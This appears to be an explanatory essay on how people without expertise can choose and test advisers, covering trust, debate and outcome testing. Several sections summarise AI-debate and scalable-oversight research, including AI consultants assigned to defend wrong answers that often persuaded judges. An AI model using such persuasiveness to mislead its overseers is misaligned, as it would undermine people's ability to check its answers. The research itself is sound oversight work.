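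Word games differ greatly from medicine. A player can do well through quick recall that he couldn't teach to anyone, whereas a surgeon's knowledge of which patients recover is what a patient wants from him. The result is still a reason to be wary of choosing a chess teacher by his tournament results or a business adviser by his wealth. It also fits the evidence that experts misjudge what beginners find difficult. A better guide is how earlier clients did after they followed the advice.

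Advisers can also build up a record in order to exploit it. In *First Impressions Matter* (2018), Julie Agnew and colleagues had people consider financial advisers' recommendations on several topics, some easy and some hard. People came to trust advisers who gave good advice on the easy topics, and kept trusting them when they gave bad advice on the hard ones.

Most people know to pay off an expensive credit card before saving at a low rate of interest. An adviser who recommends this shows some knowledge, so it is reasonable to think a little better of him. But he knows that his client can check this advice, and a dishonest adviser has good reason to be right about whatever she can check. He can profit later by recommending a fund whose fees she doesn't understand. She would learn more from his record on questions as hard as hers, but she is least able to tell whether he was right about those.

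An adviser may also treat different clients differently. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo draw on social psychology to discuss how novices' characteristics might affect experts' choices. If a mechanic is honest with customers who know about engines and overcharges the rest, an engineer's recommendation is of little use to someone who knows nothing about them. She would do better to ask other people who know as little about cars as she does.

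### Leaving the page to check its source

A reader who finds advice on a website often doesn't know who wrote it. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 45 people evaluate websites and search for information on social and political questions. Ten were historians with doctorates, ten were professional fact-checkers and 25 were Stanford University students.

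The historians and students tended to stay on a website and read it closely, and features such as an official-looking logo or domain name often misled them. The fact-checkers quickly left an unfamiliar site and opened new browser tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in much less time.

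In one task, participants compared pages from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the main professional association of American children's doctors, with tens of thousands of members. The College is a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both websites look professional, and most of the students judged the College's page more reliable. The fact-checkers quickly found out what the College was by reading about it elsewhere.

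The sample is small, and the fact-checkers had far more practice than the others because they check sources for a living. But the historians were still misled, even though they had much more experience of judging documents than an ordinary reader. This is probably because a website's owner controls everything on it, including the page about himself, but usually has less control over what other people write about him.

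The method is simple enough for the woman with the knee problem to use. If she finds a clinic's page about knee surgery, she can close it after a minute and search for the clinic's name with words such as "funding" or "complaint". She should also look past the first result, since the clinic may own that page too. The search tells her about the clinic, but even a respectable clinic can publish a bad page. She also has to decide which of the other websites to believe, so she needs to trust some sources already.

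### Optimists and sceptics

Philosophers disagree about how far these steps can take a novice. Anderson, one of the optimists, argues that citizens can judge who is trustworthy on a scientific question even though they cannot judge the science. Besides ranking experts by their credentials, she tells people to look for a consensus and for signs of dishonesty or irresponsibility, such as faking data, misrepresenting opponents, avoiding review by other experts, or repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. She thinks people go wrong less because these criteria are too hard than because they are not inclined to use them, for example when they hear only from their own political side.

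Johnny Brennan (2020) is more cautious in *Can Novices Trust Themselves to Choose Trustworthy Experts?* He thinks people can choose better if they also examine how they themselves judge experts. Someone might notice, for instance, that they look up an expert's funding only when they dislike the conclusion. Brennan admits that this does not always help. His example is William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change. Brennan thinks Happer is speaking outside his field, but asks how a novice could be expected to know that.

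Guerrero's doubts concern advisers who may have reasons to mislead. Much philosophical work on relying on other people's word starts from cases like asking a stranger for directions, where nobody has a motive to lie. He thinks a great deal of expert advice is different, because the adviser may want to sell something and knows that the client cannot check what he says. Even if she happens to get an honest answer, she could easily have met a dishonest adviser and believed him just as readily. Guerrero concludes that she does not know the answer is true if she has only the adviser's word. She needs some check on him, though he allows that records of success and integrity can provide one when they exist.

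In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if people without expertise have no way to test it, either directly or through a connected field. Car repair is not an island, because a customer can drive the car. Theoretical physics isn't one either, because engineers use it and anyone can see whether a bridge stands. Moral judgement and the appreciation of art may be islands.

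On an island, people have to use their own judgement of the subject to choose a teacher. A beginner with poor taste in music may pick a critic who shares it. The critic's lessons then make the beginner's taste worse, and he relies on that taste to choose his next critic. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He does not think people on an island are helpless, but they can follow the procedure conscientiously and still move further from the truth, like the recruit who spends years in a sect and grows surer of its teaching.

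The most general objection comes from Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He agrees that the criteria are good ones and that people use them. He denies that novices can use them to find out whether they are trusting the right side, because this takes expertise. His main example is the dispute over climate change:

- A novice who counts the experts will hear that climate scientists agree only because of groupthink. To answer this, she would have to know how far scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. Every scientist relies on others heavily, and the right amount varies even between parts of the same discipline.
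- If she looks at credentials, she will find that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the sceptics.
- If she asks about interests, the sceptics will reply that climate scientists depend on grants and on the approval of their colleagues.
- If she looks at past predictions, they will say that somebody has manipulated the temperature record.

Levy thinks that these replies are false, but that a novice who seriously wonders whom to believe has no way to tell.

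A novice who tries to settle which of two experts is right is like an expert who judges a subject outside his own, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A specialist in the evolution of viruses, for example, is not a reliable judge of whether a lockdown does more good than harm. The novice has even less to go on than the specialist.

According to Levy, people who apply the criteria for judging experts are extending trust they already have. A New York Times reader and a Fox News viewer may each see a caption giving an expert's university and position. Both believe the expert because they trust the outlet, and Levy considers both responses rational. They end up with different beliefs because they started by trusting different sources, and telling them both to check credentials would not bring their beliefs closer together.

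### Using the steps on an ordinary choice

Levy's argument is persuasive for the disputes he discusses, but those disputes are an unusual sample. As he says, a dispute tends not to last when the record is clear and easy to understand. The disputes that do last are therefore the ones in which the criteria have failed, often because one side has spent money on imitating expertise. Judging the criteria only by these disputes overlooks the quacks people have already used them to reject.

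Most people who need advice are also not taking part in a public controversy. No industry gains from confusing the public about whether a particular mechanic in Leeds overcharges. His customers may not know only because they haven't looked him up, and a reminder to do so could save them money.

Extending trust can also be very useful if the original trust was well founded, which novices can sometimes test themselves. Goldman suggests that once novices have confirmed from results that a few people are experts, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. Each step loses some reliability. If each of three recommendations in a chain is 90 percent likely to be sound and one bad recommendation ruins the chain, the whole chain is sound only about 73 percent of the time. This is still far better than nothing, and it rests partly on results the novice has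 checked.

Novices are probably better at rejecting bad advisers than at ranking good ones. Grundmann observes that signs of fraud or bias are a reason not to follow someone, but their absence doesn't show expertise, since many honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject. He thinks agreement among experts is the best positive sign, though a novice who relies on it must first know who the experts are. He therefore starts with the scientific community as a whole. As long as it trains its members well, lets them compete openly and rewards criticism, a layperson may assume that they have some expertise and follow what most of them believe. If she learns that these conditions no longer hold, as happened with Nazi race theory, she should stop. Levy would correctly reply that this works only for people who already trust science, but many patients do trust it.

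Guerrero and Levy both think novices need help from institutions. Guerrero proposes a public database listing experts' credentials, past results and evidence about their honesty. A court or newspaper could then question a hundred experts drawn at random, so it couldn't pick the one who says what it wants. He admits somebody would have to pay for the database and make sure it was run honestly. Levy would rather make reliable sources more visible and persuade already trusted institutions to endorse well-tested claims. He compares this to the trade associations and laws that developed when buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

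The woman with the painful knee has to decide without such a database. She can look up both clinicians on their professional registers rather than on their own websites, and drop either one if he has no licence or a history of misleading patients. If both pass, she can ask her family doctor to suggest a third clinician who earns nothing from either plan, and let him examine her before she mentions the other two opinions. She can also ask the surgeon what proportion of patients with knees like hers he sends home without an operation. If he truthfully says half, his recommendation counts for more than if he operates on nearly everyone. The third clinician may have a view on whether the surgeon is telling the truth.

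## Making several advisers check one another

If the third clinician thinks the surgeon is wrong, the woman with the painful knee can take his objection back to the surgeon and hear the reply, rather than just counting it as a vote against an operation. She could not have found the weak point in the surgeon's case herself, but she may be able to follow an argument about it once someone else has pointed it out.

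Goldman distinguishes two ways in which such an exchange can justify her in believing one side. She has direct justification if she has good reason to think that an argument's premises are true and that they support its conclusion. Novices seldom have such reason, because they cannot check most of an expert's premises. She may also get indirect justification from how the two experts argue. Suppose the physiotherapist cites a trial in which exercise worked as well as surgery. The surgeon replies that the trial left out patients whose knees lock, as hers does, and the physiotherapist has no answer. The surgeon also replies to the physiotherapist's next two points, again without getting an answer, and the physiotherapist never finds an objection to the surgeon's own evidence. She cannot tell whether the surgeon's replies are correct, but she can infer that the surgeon probably knows more about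 the question and that his conclusion is therefore more likely to be right.

Goldman thinks it is a sign of expertise, though not a conclusive one, when someone's rebuttals go unanswered. He puts less weight on how quickly and smoothly someone replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy doubts that even rebuttals help much when both sides have prepared. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

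Unanswered rebuttals are therefore most informative when nobody has rehearsed, as with two clinicians who have never met. Even then, the woman should give more weight to whether each side has answered the other's main argument than to the number of rebuttals left unanswered. Someone who raises 20 weak objections in ten minutes leaves his opponent no time to answer most of them.

### Arguments that all sound right

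In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls being able to follow every argument in a dispute but not choose between them. When he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote ancient history, it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he could not believe he had been taken in. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

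Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after he read other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another: Noah's flood could not have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since most of these theories had to be false and all of them had seemed practically proven, Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and refuses to let a good argument change his mind.

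Alexander defends this with Bayes' rule. If false arguments in a field convince him as often as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the opinion he had before. He still trusts his own reasoning on most questions, except when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also admits that only people who never learn this caution can discover that something basic and widely accepted is wrong.

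His experience with the cranks suggests a test that a novice can use in any subject. She can read good defences of three theories that cannot all be true and count how many convince her. If all three do, she should stop judging arguments in that subject by how convincing they seem. But his solution requires an established view to fall back on, so it may not help the woman with the knee problem, whose two licensed clinicians both belong to the medical establishment. Alexander also read each author separately and at book length. He might have done better if Velikovsky and an archaeologist had had to answer each other point by point.

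### Testing an ability that the judge lacks

The colour-blind man can test his friend without assessing any arguments, by asking him ten times whether he has swapped two balls. A friend who is only guessing has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right every time. Even a real expert can slip, so the man might allow one mistake. The chance of guessing at least nine correctly is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent.

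The result means little unless the man runs the test properly. If his friend can see his shoulders move when he swaps the balls, ten correct answers prove nothing about the balls. If the man chooses when to swap instead of tossing a coin, his friend may guess the swaps from his habits. Even after a perfect test, the man does not know which ball is red, and he has no new reason to believe what his friend says about wine or mortgages.

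Emily Rosa was nine when she began using a test of this kind on practitioners of therapeutic touch, who say they can feel an energy field around a patient's body. *A Close Look at Therapeutic Touch* (1998), which she wrote with her mother, Linda, and two colleagues, reports the results. Each practitioner put both hands through a screen, and Emily tossed a coin to choose which one to hold her own hand over. The 21 practitioners named the correct hand in 123 of 280 trials, or 44 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The test showed that they could not feel her energy field, and Emily did not need to know anything about energy fields to run it.

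Few advisers make claims that anyone can test so neatly. A patient could send the same scan to a reading service twice under different names. If the two reports contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the service has been consistent, but it may have made the same mistake twice.

### Interactive proofs and debates

In the 1980s the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed a general theory of such tests in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has little time but can ask questions and toss coins. An honest prover must nearly always be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover, however dishonest, may have more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. The verifier can reduce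 that chance by running more rounds.

The verifier does not have to trust the prover, but he does have to carry out his own part correctly, and the statement has to be precise enough for him to ask questions that a liar cannot reliably answer. "These two balls look different" is precise enough, unlike "you need an operation."

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, added a second prover who argues against the first. They wanted a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge. Two systems give answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

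One of their examples is counting prime numbers, which is easy to show with a small range. There are 25 primes between 1 and 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 after that. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and asks her to split it again. Alice can put the extra prime wherever she likes, but after at most seven splits she has to defend a claim about a single number, for example that 99 is prime. The judge only has to check her additions and notice that 99 is 9 times 11. For a range of a million numbers, about 20 splits would be enough.

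Irving and colleagues prove a general result about a judge who can only do quick calculations. Such a judge can check an answer that comes with a short proof. If he listens to two debaters who both play perfectly, he can settle a class of problems called PSPACE, which is probably much larger than the class he can check with short proofs. PSPACE includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge need not read the whole debate. The number of points he has to look at grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem, so doubling the size adds just a few more.

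The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistake in his final check and that the debaters play perfectly, which real debaters do not. Irving and colleagues say that whether debate works with people also depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, a question they leave to experiment. Debaters also need evidence that they cannot fake, so they cannot usefully debate, for example, whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays covered.

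An argument about a knee may never come down to anything as simple as 99. If the surgeon and the physiotherapist keep narrowing their disagreement, they might end up arguing about whether a trial measured pain properly, which the patient cannot judge, or about whether it included patients whose knees lock, which she could settle by reading the list of who was allowed to take part.

### Experiments in which judges heard both sides

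Researchers usually test debate on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Two debaters each defend one answer, and a judge chooses between them. For comparison, other judges question a single adviser who defends an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Researchers call this consultancy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story but had AI systems debate. These judges lacked only access to the text, and could have answered most of the questions if they had read it.

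Two later studies, both with AI systems as the advisers, come closer to a novice's situation because their judges lacked knowledge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, and asked them whether claims about the disease were true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose obscure scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the subject.

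| Study | Judges | What the judges lacked | Correct without help | Correct with one adviser | Correct with two opposed debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Knowledge of the research | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
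| Carro and colleagues | People | Knowledge of the subject | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

In every row, the judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser, but they were far more accurate when they lacked only the story. In those studies, the debaters could quote from the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so a debater with the wrong answer could not invent a passage, and his opponent could show the judge the one that mattered. A patient is like these judges if the surgeon has her scan report and she doesn't, since the physiotherapist could read her the decisive line. If she has the scan but cannot interpret it, she is more like the judges in the last two rows.

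Carro and colleagues' result is also less certain than it looks. The accuracy of judges who read a debate rose from 41 to 58 percent, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But they had started 10 points below the judges who questioned a single adviser. The two groups ended 9 points apart, and with only about 90 and 80 people in them, that gap could easily be due to chance. Even after the debate, the judges were not much more accurate than a coin toss.

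The results for a single adviser are more worrying, because people often followed him whether he was right or wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49 percent of judges who started with the right answer kept it after an adviser argued for the wrong one. When the judge was wrong and the adviser was right, 75 percent of judges changed their minds.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer is in much the same position as these judges. However, an ordinary AI system is not instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time. An adviser who is usually right would leave people better informed than the one in the experiments did, so consultancy makes single advisers look worse than they normally are.

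Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of persuasiveness by having each AI debater write several arguments and use the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges chose the right answer more often when both debaters became more persuasive, but less often when a single adviser did. In these debates, the extra skill helped the debater defending the right answer more than its opponent. This may depend on the verified quotations, because skill at finding evidence is most useful when there is evidence to find. When Michael and colleagues used an AI model from 2023 as the debater, they found no difference between debate and a single adviser.

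### When a critic helps

In much of the research with AI judges, the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic. The judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on all of them. But they did clearly better with a debate than with no help only when the researchers had hidden a text from them. On the other questions, debate made little difference or gave mixed results.

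Kenton and colleagues also let the single adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real adviser would. The judges found the adviser equally convincing whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judges were slightly less likely to accept a right answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

An opponent does not always help, though. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge checked what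 the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when given a criticism, treating it as one more opinion to summarise.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit and that further rounds added nothing measurable. People may behave differently from AI judges, and a knee is harder to check than a computer program. Still, a patient can easily make the same mistake as the two unsuccessful judges. If she hears that the physiotherapist disagrees, she may note only that opinions differ and forget to ask whether his objection is true.

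Asking several copies of the same AI model is a poor substitute for asking different advisers. Carro and colleagues put AI judges in panels of three to discuss a debate. When all three were the same model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while one that alone had a wrong answer gave it up only 18 percent. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance.

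### Answers that are more popular than people expect

People can also combine their opinions by voting, without discussion. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and gave confident judges' votes more weight, the groups chose correctly 65 percent of the time after a debate, up from 46 percent before it. Letting people talk after the debate did not improve the results. But a vote gives the wrong answer if most voters share a mistake, and the confident voters may be wrong.

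Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way round this. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 out of 100 people say yes, and on average they expect 75 percent to agree with them. The 35 who say no know that the capital is Harrisburg and that the mistake is common, so on average they expect 70 percent to say yes. Across all 100 people, the average prediction is that about 27 percent will say no. The actual figure is 35 percent, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

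Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote.

The method works only if the people who know the answer also know that others don't. Experts often fail to realize this, as the algebra teachers did when they predicted which problems pupils would find hard. If the 35 people who know about Harrisburg thought it was common knowledge and expected 90 percent to say no, the average prediction for "no" would rise to about 48 percent. The actual 35 percent would then be lower than predicted, and the method would choose Philadelphia.

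It can also favour cranks. If 4 in 100 doctors believe in a worthless treatment and everyone expects only 2 to, the treatment counts as surprisingly popular. A patient cannot survey 100 surgeons, but she can borrow the second question and ask each clinician what most of his colleagues would recommend. If he says most would operate but he would not, he at least knows the usual view and should be able to explain why he rejects it. A crank could say the same, so the explanation matters more than the fact that he disagrees.

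### Using a second opinion

Suppose the third clinician examines the woman before she tells him what the others think, and he sides with the physiotherapist. She now has two recommendations against one, but before she counts them, she can ask the advisers to respond to one another.

1. She asks each clinician for his main reason and writes it down in words that he accepts as accurate. The surgeon says that her knee locks because a flap of cartilage catches in the joint. The third clinician says that exercise works as well as surgery for most torn cartilage.
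2. She looks for what they agree on. Levy notes that it may take less expertise to choose between answers than to find one, partly because the person choosing can build on the points that the experts share. If both clinicians say that the decision depends on whether the knee really locks, she can ignore most of the rest.
3. She takes each reason to the other clinician and asks what is wrong with it. "Dr Hill says exercise works as well in most cases. Does that include knees like mine?" is a better question than "Do you still think I need an operation?", which invites him to repeat himself. One round is usually enough, and she should not treat a delay in answering an email as a failure to answer.
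4. She checks whatever she can. If the surgeon says that the trials left out patients with locked knees, she can ask for the name of a trial and read who took part. She can also describe exactly what her knee does, since the surgeon may call it locking when it is only stiff for a moment after she has been sitting.
5. If they still disagree, she asks the surgeon what she would lose by waiting three months. If he says that the delay could damage the joint, she takes that claim to the third clinician as well. If he says that she would lose very little, she can try the exercises first, because she can still have the operation afterwards.

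## Testing guidance by what happens to those who use it

If the woman with the painful knee does the exercises for three months, she will be able to tell without any medical knowledge whether her knee still locks on the stairs. Goldman uses an eclipse to illustrate how people can later check a claim they could not judge when it was made. Suppose someone in 2000 says there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 can only guess whether he is right, but on the day anyone in the streets of Santa Fe can look up and see.

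The example shows how a novice with no opinions on a subject can still use an adviser's record. She marks only those of his answers that have become checkable since he gave them. If he is repeatedly right about things that people like her could not check at the time, she can infer that he has some way of knowing that she lacks, even if she never finds out what it is. Goldman applies the same reasoning to repairs. An untrained person cannot say what would fix a broken air-conditioning system, but she can see whether it starts working again after somebody treats it. Goldman adds that it should recover faster than untreated systems do, and this comparison is the hardest part of most tests.

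In *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which a result settles an argument. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Hume points out that the kinsmen would have had equally fine palates if nobody had ever emptied the cask, though they would have found it harder to convince the bystanders. The same is true of many good advisers, so a novice should not think less of someone merely because events have never tested his advice. The key also confirmed only that the kinsmen could taste leather and iron, not that they were right to call the wine good.

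### Comparing users with similar people

An outcome test compares what happens to people who use some guidance with what happens to similar people who do not. To see why the second group matters, suppose a clinic gives 100 people with back pain a sheet of exercises, and 91 recover within six weeks. The clinic can truthfully advertise this figure, but if 90 percent of people with such pain recover in six weeks without the sheet, it may have helped one person or nobody.

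She can learn even less from one patient's recovery. Suppose she thinks the sheet is equally likely to be useless, so that 90 percent of its users recover, or excellent, so that 99 percent do. If the patient recovers, the probability that the sheet is excellent rises from 50 to only about 52 percent. It would take 25 recoveries in a row to bring the odds that it is excellent above 10 to 1. She would learn more if the patient did not recover, because that is ten times as likely with a useless sheet. The probability that the sheet is excellent would then drop from 50 to 9 percent.

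The clinic should decide what counts as success before it looks at any results. If it measures 20 unrelated things, such as sleep, mood and grip strength, and each comparison has the usual 1 in 20 risk of mistaking luck for an effect, there is a 64 percent chance that a useless sheet will seem to improve at least one of them. The clinic should also not rely only on how much people think the guidance helped, since the players in Levari's word games misjudged how much guidance had helped them.

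Choosing the comparison group is harder. People who ask for an exercise sheet may be fitter or more determined to get well than those who don't. They also tend to ask when their pain is at its worst, so on average they would feel better a month later whatever they did. The clinic can deal with both problems by tossing a coin to decide whether each patient gets the sheet. Fit patients and patients on a bad day are then equally likely to end up in either group.

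A clinic testing an exercise sheet has to count everyone it gave the sheet to, including those who gave up. Suppose that 60 out of 100 patients keep doing the exercises and 40 stop. If 54 of the first group improve but only 16 of the second, 70 patients improve in total. If 70 out of 100 also improve without the sheet, it made no difference on average. But a clinic that reported only the patients who kept going could claim a success rate of 90 percent, compared with 70 percent without the sheet.

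Detecting a small improvement also requires large groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a sheet raises the recovery rate from 90 to 95 percent, the clinic would need about 430 people who receive the sheet and about 430 who don't. A patient cannot run such a trial, but she can ask whether anyone has.

If the guidance is meant to teach, the test should come some time later and use problems the guidance did not cover. A test on the same afternoon with the same examples mostly measures whether people remember the examples. An early test can also make the wrong teachers look best, as the first exam tended to do at the Air Force Academy.

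### Whether good advice improves later answers

People can use advice to answer one question without learning anything that helps them answer the next. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) examined whether good advice also makes people better at answering new questions by themselves.

In the last of three experiments, 160 students estimated distances by air between European capitals. They did the first ten without help. For each of the next 20, they wrote down an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then change their own. The adviser was either the most or the least accurate of 76 people who had done the task earlier. The researchers assigned the advisers at random and told half of the students how their adviser had ranked.

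Schultze and colleagues measured learning using only the distances students estimated for each new pair of cities before seeing the advice on it. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true distance.

| Adviser | Did the student know the adviser's rank? | Error before any advice | Error on new distances, after advice on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate of 76 | Yes | 68% | 32% |
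| Most accurate of 76 | No | 56% | 37% |
| Least accurate of 76 | Yes | 63% | 66% |
| Least accurate of 76 | No | 58% | 67% |

Students with the good adviser became much more accurate, and those with the bad one did not change significantly. Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, because in the first experiment students who received no advice did not improve.

The students' opinions of their advisers were much less informative than these results. Those who did not know the ranks guessed that the good adviser was wrong by 37 percent on average and the bad one by 49 percent. The true figures were 22 and 146 percent. They could tell which kind of adviser was better, but they greatly underestimated the difference.

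A second experiment suggests that an adviser need not be outstanding to help. In it, 132 students guessed the weights of objects such as a hammer. On new objects, the average error was 84 percent for students advised by the best of 61 earlier participants, 120 percent for those with a middling adviser, and 199 percent for those without advice. The difference between the two advised groups could be due to chance.

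These experiments have most of the features of a good outcome test, but each took place in a single session, so nobody knows whether the students would have done as well a month later. Schultze and colleagues think the students improved mainly by noticing that their estimates were generally higher or lower than the adviser's and adjusting them. A student who had been guessing 5,000 kilometres for most pairs of capitals could improve a great deal this way without learning any geography. This is still useful, but it is much less than understanding why a treatment works.

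### Good results that hide bad service

A taxi passenger who does not know the city reaches her hotel whether the driver takes a short route or a long one. She can learn almost nothing from arriving about how well he served her, which makes the ride a credence good. Researchers can still test drivers by comparing the routes they take with the shortest ones.

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports such a test in Athens. Five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, as Balafoutas explains in *Don't get taken for a ride* (2013). They travelled in groups of three, taking separate taxis from the same place to the same destination at almost the same time. One passenger named only the destination, in Greek. Another added, also in Greek, that he did not know the city, and a foreigner said the same in English. Fares follow the same rules all over Greece,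 so a driver could expect a Greek visitor to know the fares but not the roads, and a foreigner to know neither. Each passenger carried a hidden GPS device that recorded the route, from which the researchers calculated the correct fare.

Drivers took longer detours with both kinds of stranger than with the local passenger. They overcharged foreigners on 23 percent of rides and Greek speakers on 6 percent, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter's 2017 survey of such experiments. An overcharged passenger paid about 3 euros too much, while the detours cost less than 1 euro on average. Most drivers were honest even with foreigners, who could not have caught them and would never see them again.

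The people in an outcome test have to resemble the user in whatever affects how the adviser treats them. A foreigner who wants to know whether a city's taxi drivers are honest should ask other foreigners, and a customer who knows nothing about engines should ask other such customers about a mechanic.

The Athens study also shows why readers should be cautious about early results. A first version by Balafoutas and colleagues (2011) covered 174 rides and suggested that drivers cheated passengers in suits more than passengers in casual clothes. The published article, with twice as many rides, concluded that a passenger's apparent income seemed to have no effect.

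Computer repairs are harder to test because an unnecessary repair can be an honest mistake, but researchers can get round this by breaking the computers themselves. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), testers took machines with the same faulty memory module to 61 Austrian shops. They followed the same script, except that half said they had insurance. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, report that the average bill was about 70 euros without insurance and more than 80 percent higher with it. The shops mainly replaced more parts than necessary and charged for too much working time. An insured customer could easily have recommended the shop because her computer worked and she paid nothing.

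A user can sometimes borrow these methods. She can follow her taxi on a map, or ask an adviser a question she can already answer reliably. If she cannot check his work at all, she may do better to make him responsible for the result. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a laboratory market with 936 participants in which only the seller knew whether a buyer needed an expensive service or a cheap one. The researchers compared a rule that made sellers provide a service that met the buyer's need with one that only stopped them from charging for a service they had not delivered.

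| Rule for sellers | Share of possible trades that took place | Share of the possible gains that buyers and sellers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The service must meet the buyer's need | 82% | 84% |
| The price must match the service delivered | 50% | 16% |
| No rule | 45% | 18% |

A guaranteed result helped this market far more than an honest description of the service. But a guarantee requires a result that outsiders can confirm. As Kerschbamer and Sutter point out, a court can hardly tell whether a patient's headache has gone, and a repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason. A guarantee also does not prevent unnecessary work, since a driver who takes the long way still gets his passenger to the hotel.

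### Rare harms, long delays and choices nobody can undo

Even a well-designed test can miss a rare harm. Suppose a food supplement seriously injures 1 user in 1,000. If 300 people take it in a trial, there is a 74 percent chance that none of them will be injured. The trial would need about 3,000 users to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one injury.

The researchers also have to recognise the injury as an effect of the supplement. If the supplement causes a rash that nobody gets otherwise, a single case is enough to raise suspicion. But suppose 10 in every 1,000 people would have a heart attack anyway, and the supplement raises that to 11. A trial needs more than 160,000 people in each group to detect the difference. A friend who truthfully says she has taken the supplement for years without trouble gives almost no evidence that it is safe.

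Results that take years to appear may be out of date when they arrive. By the time a surgeon can report how knees fare ten years after an operation, the surgeon may perform it differently. Researchers therefore measure an earlier result, such as pain after six months, but it may not predict the later one.

In the arts, Hume recommends judging a work by whether it still pleases people after a very long time. He says that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a while, but that Homer, who pleased people in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago, still pleases them in Paris and London. Readers in distant countries and centuries have less reason to flatter or envy a poet, so their agreement is good evidence of the poet's quality. This test can't help someone choose a new novel.

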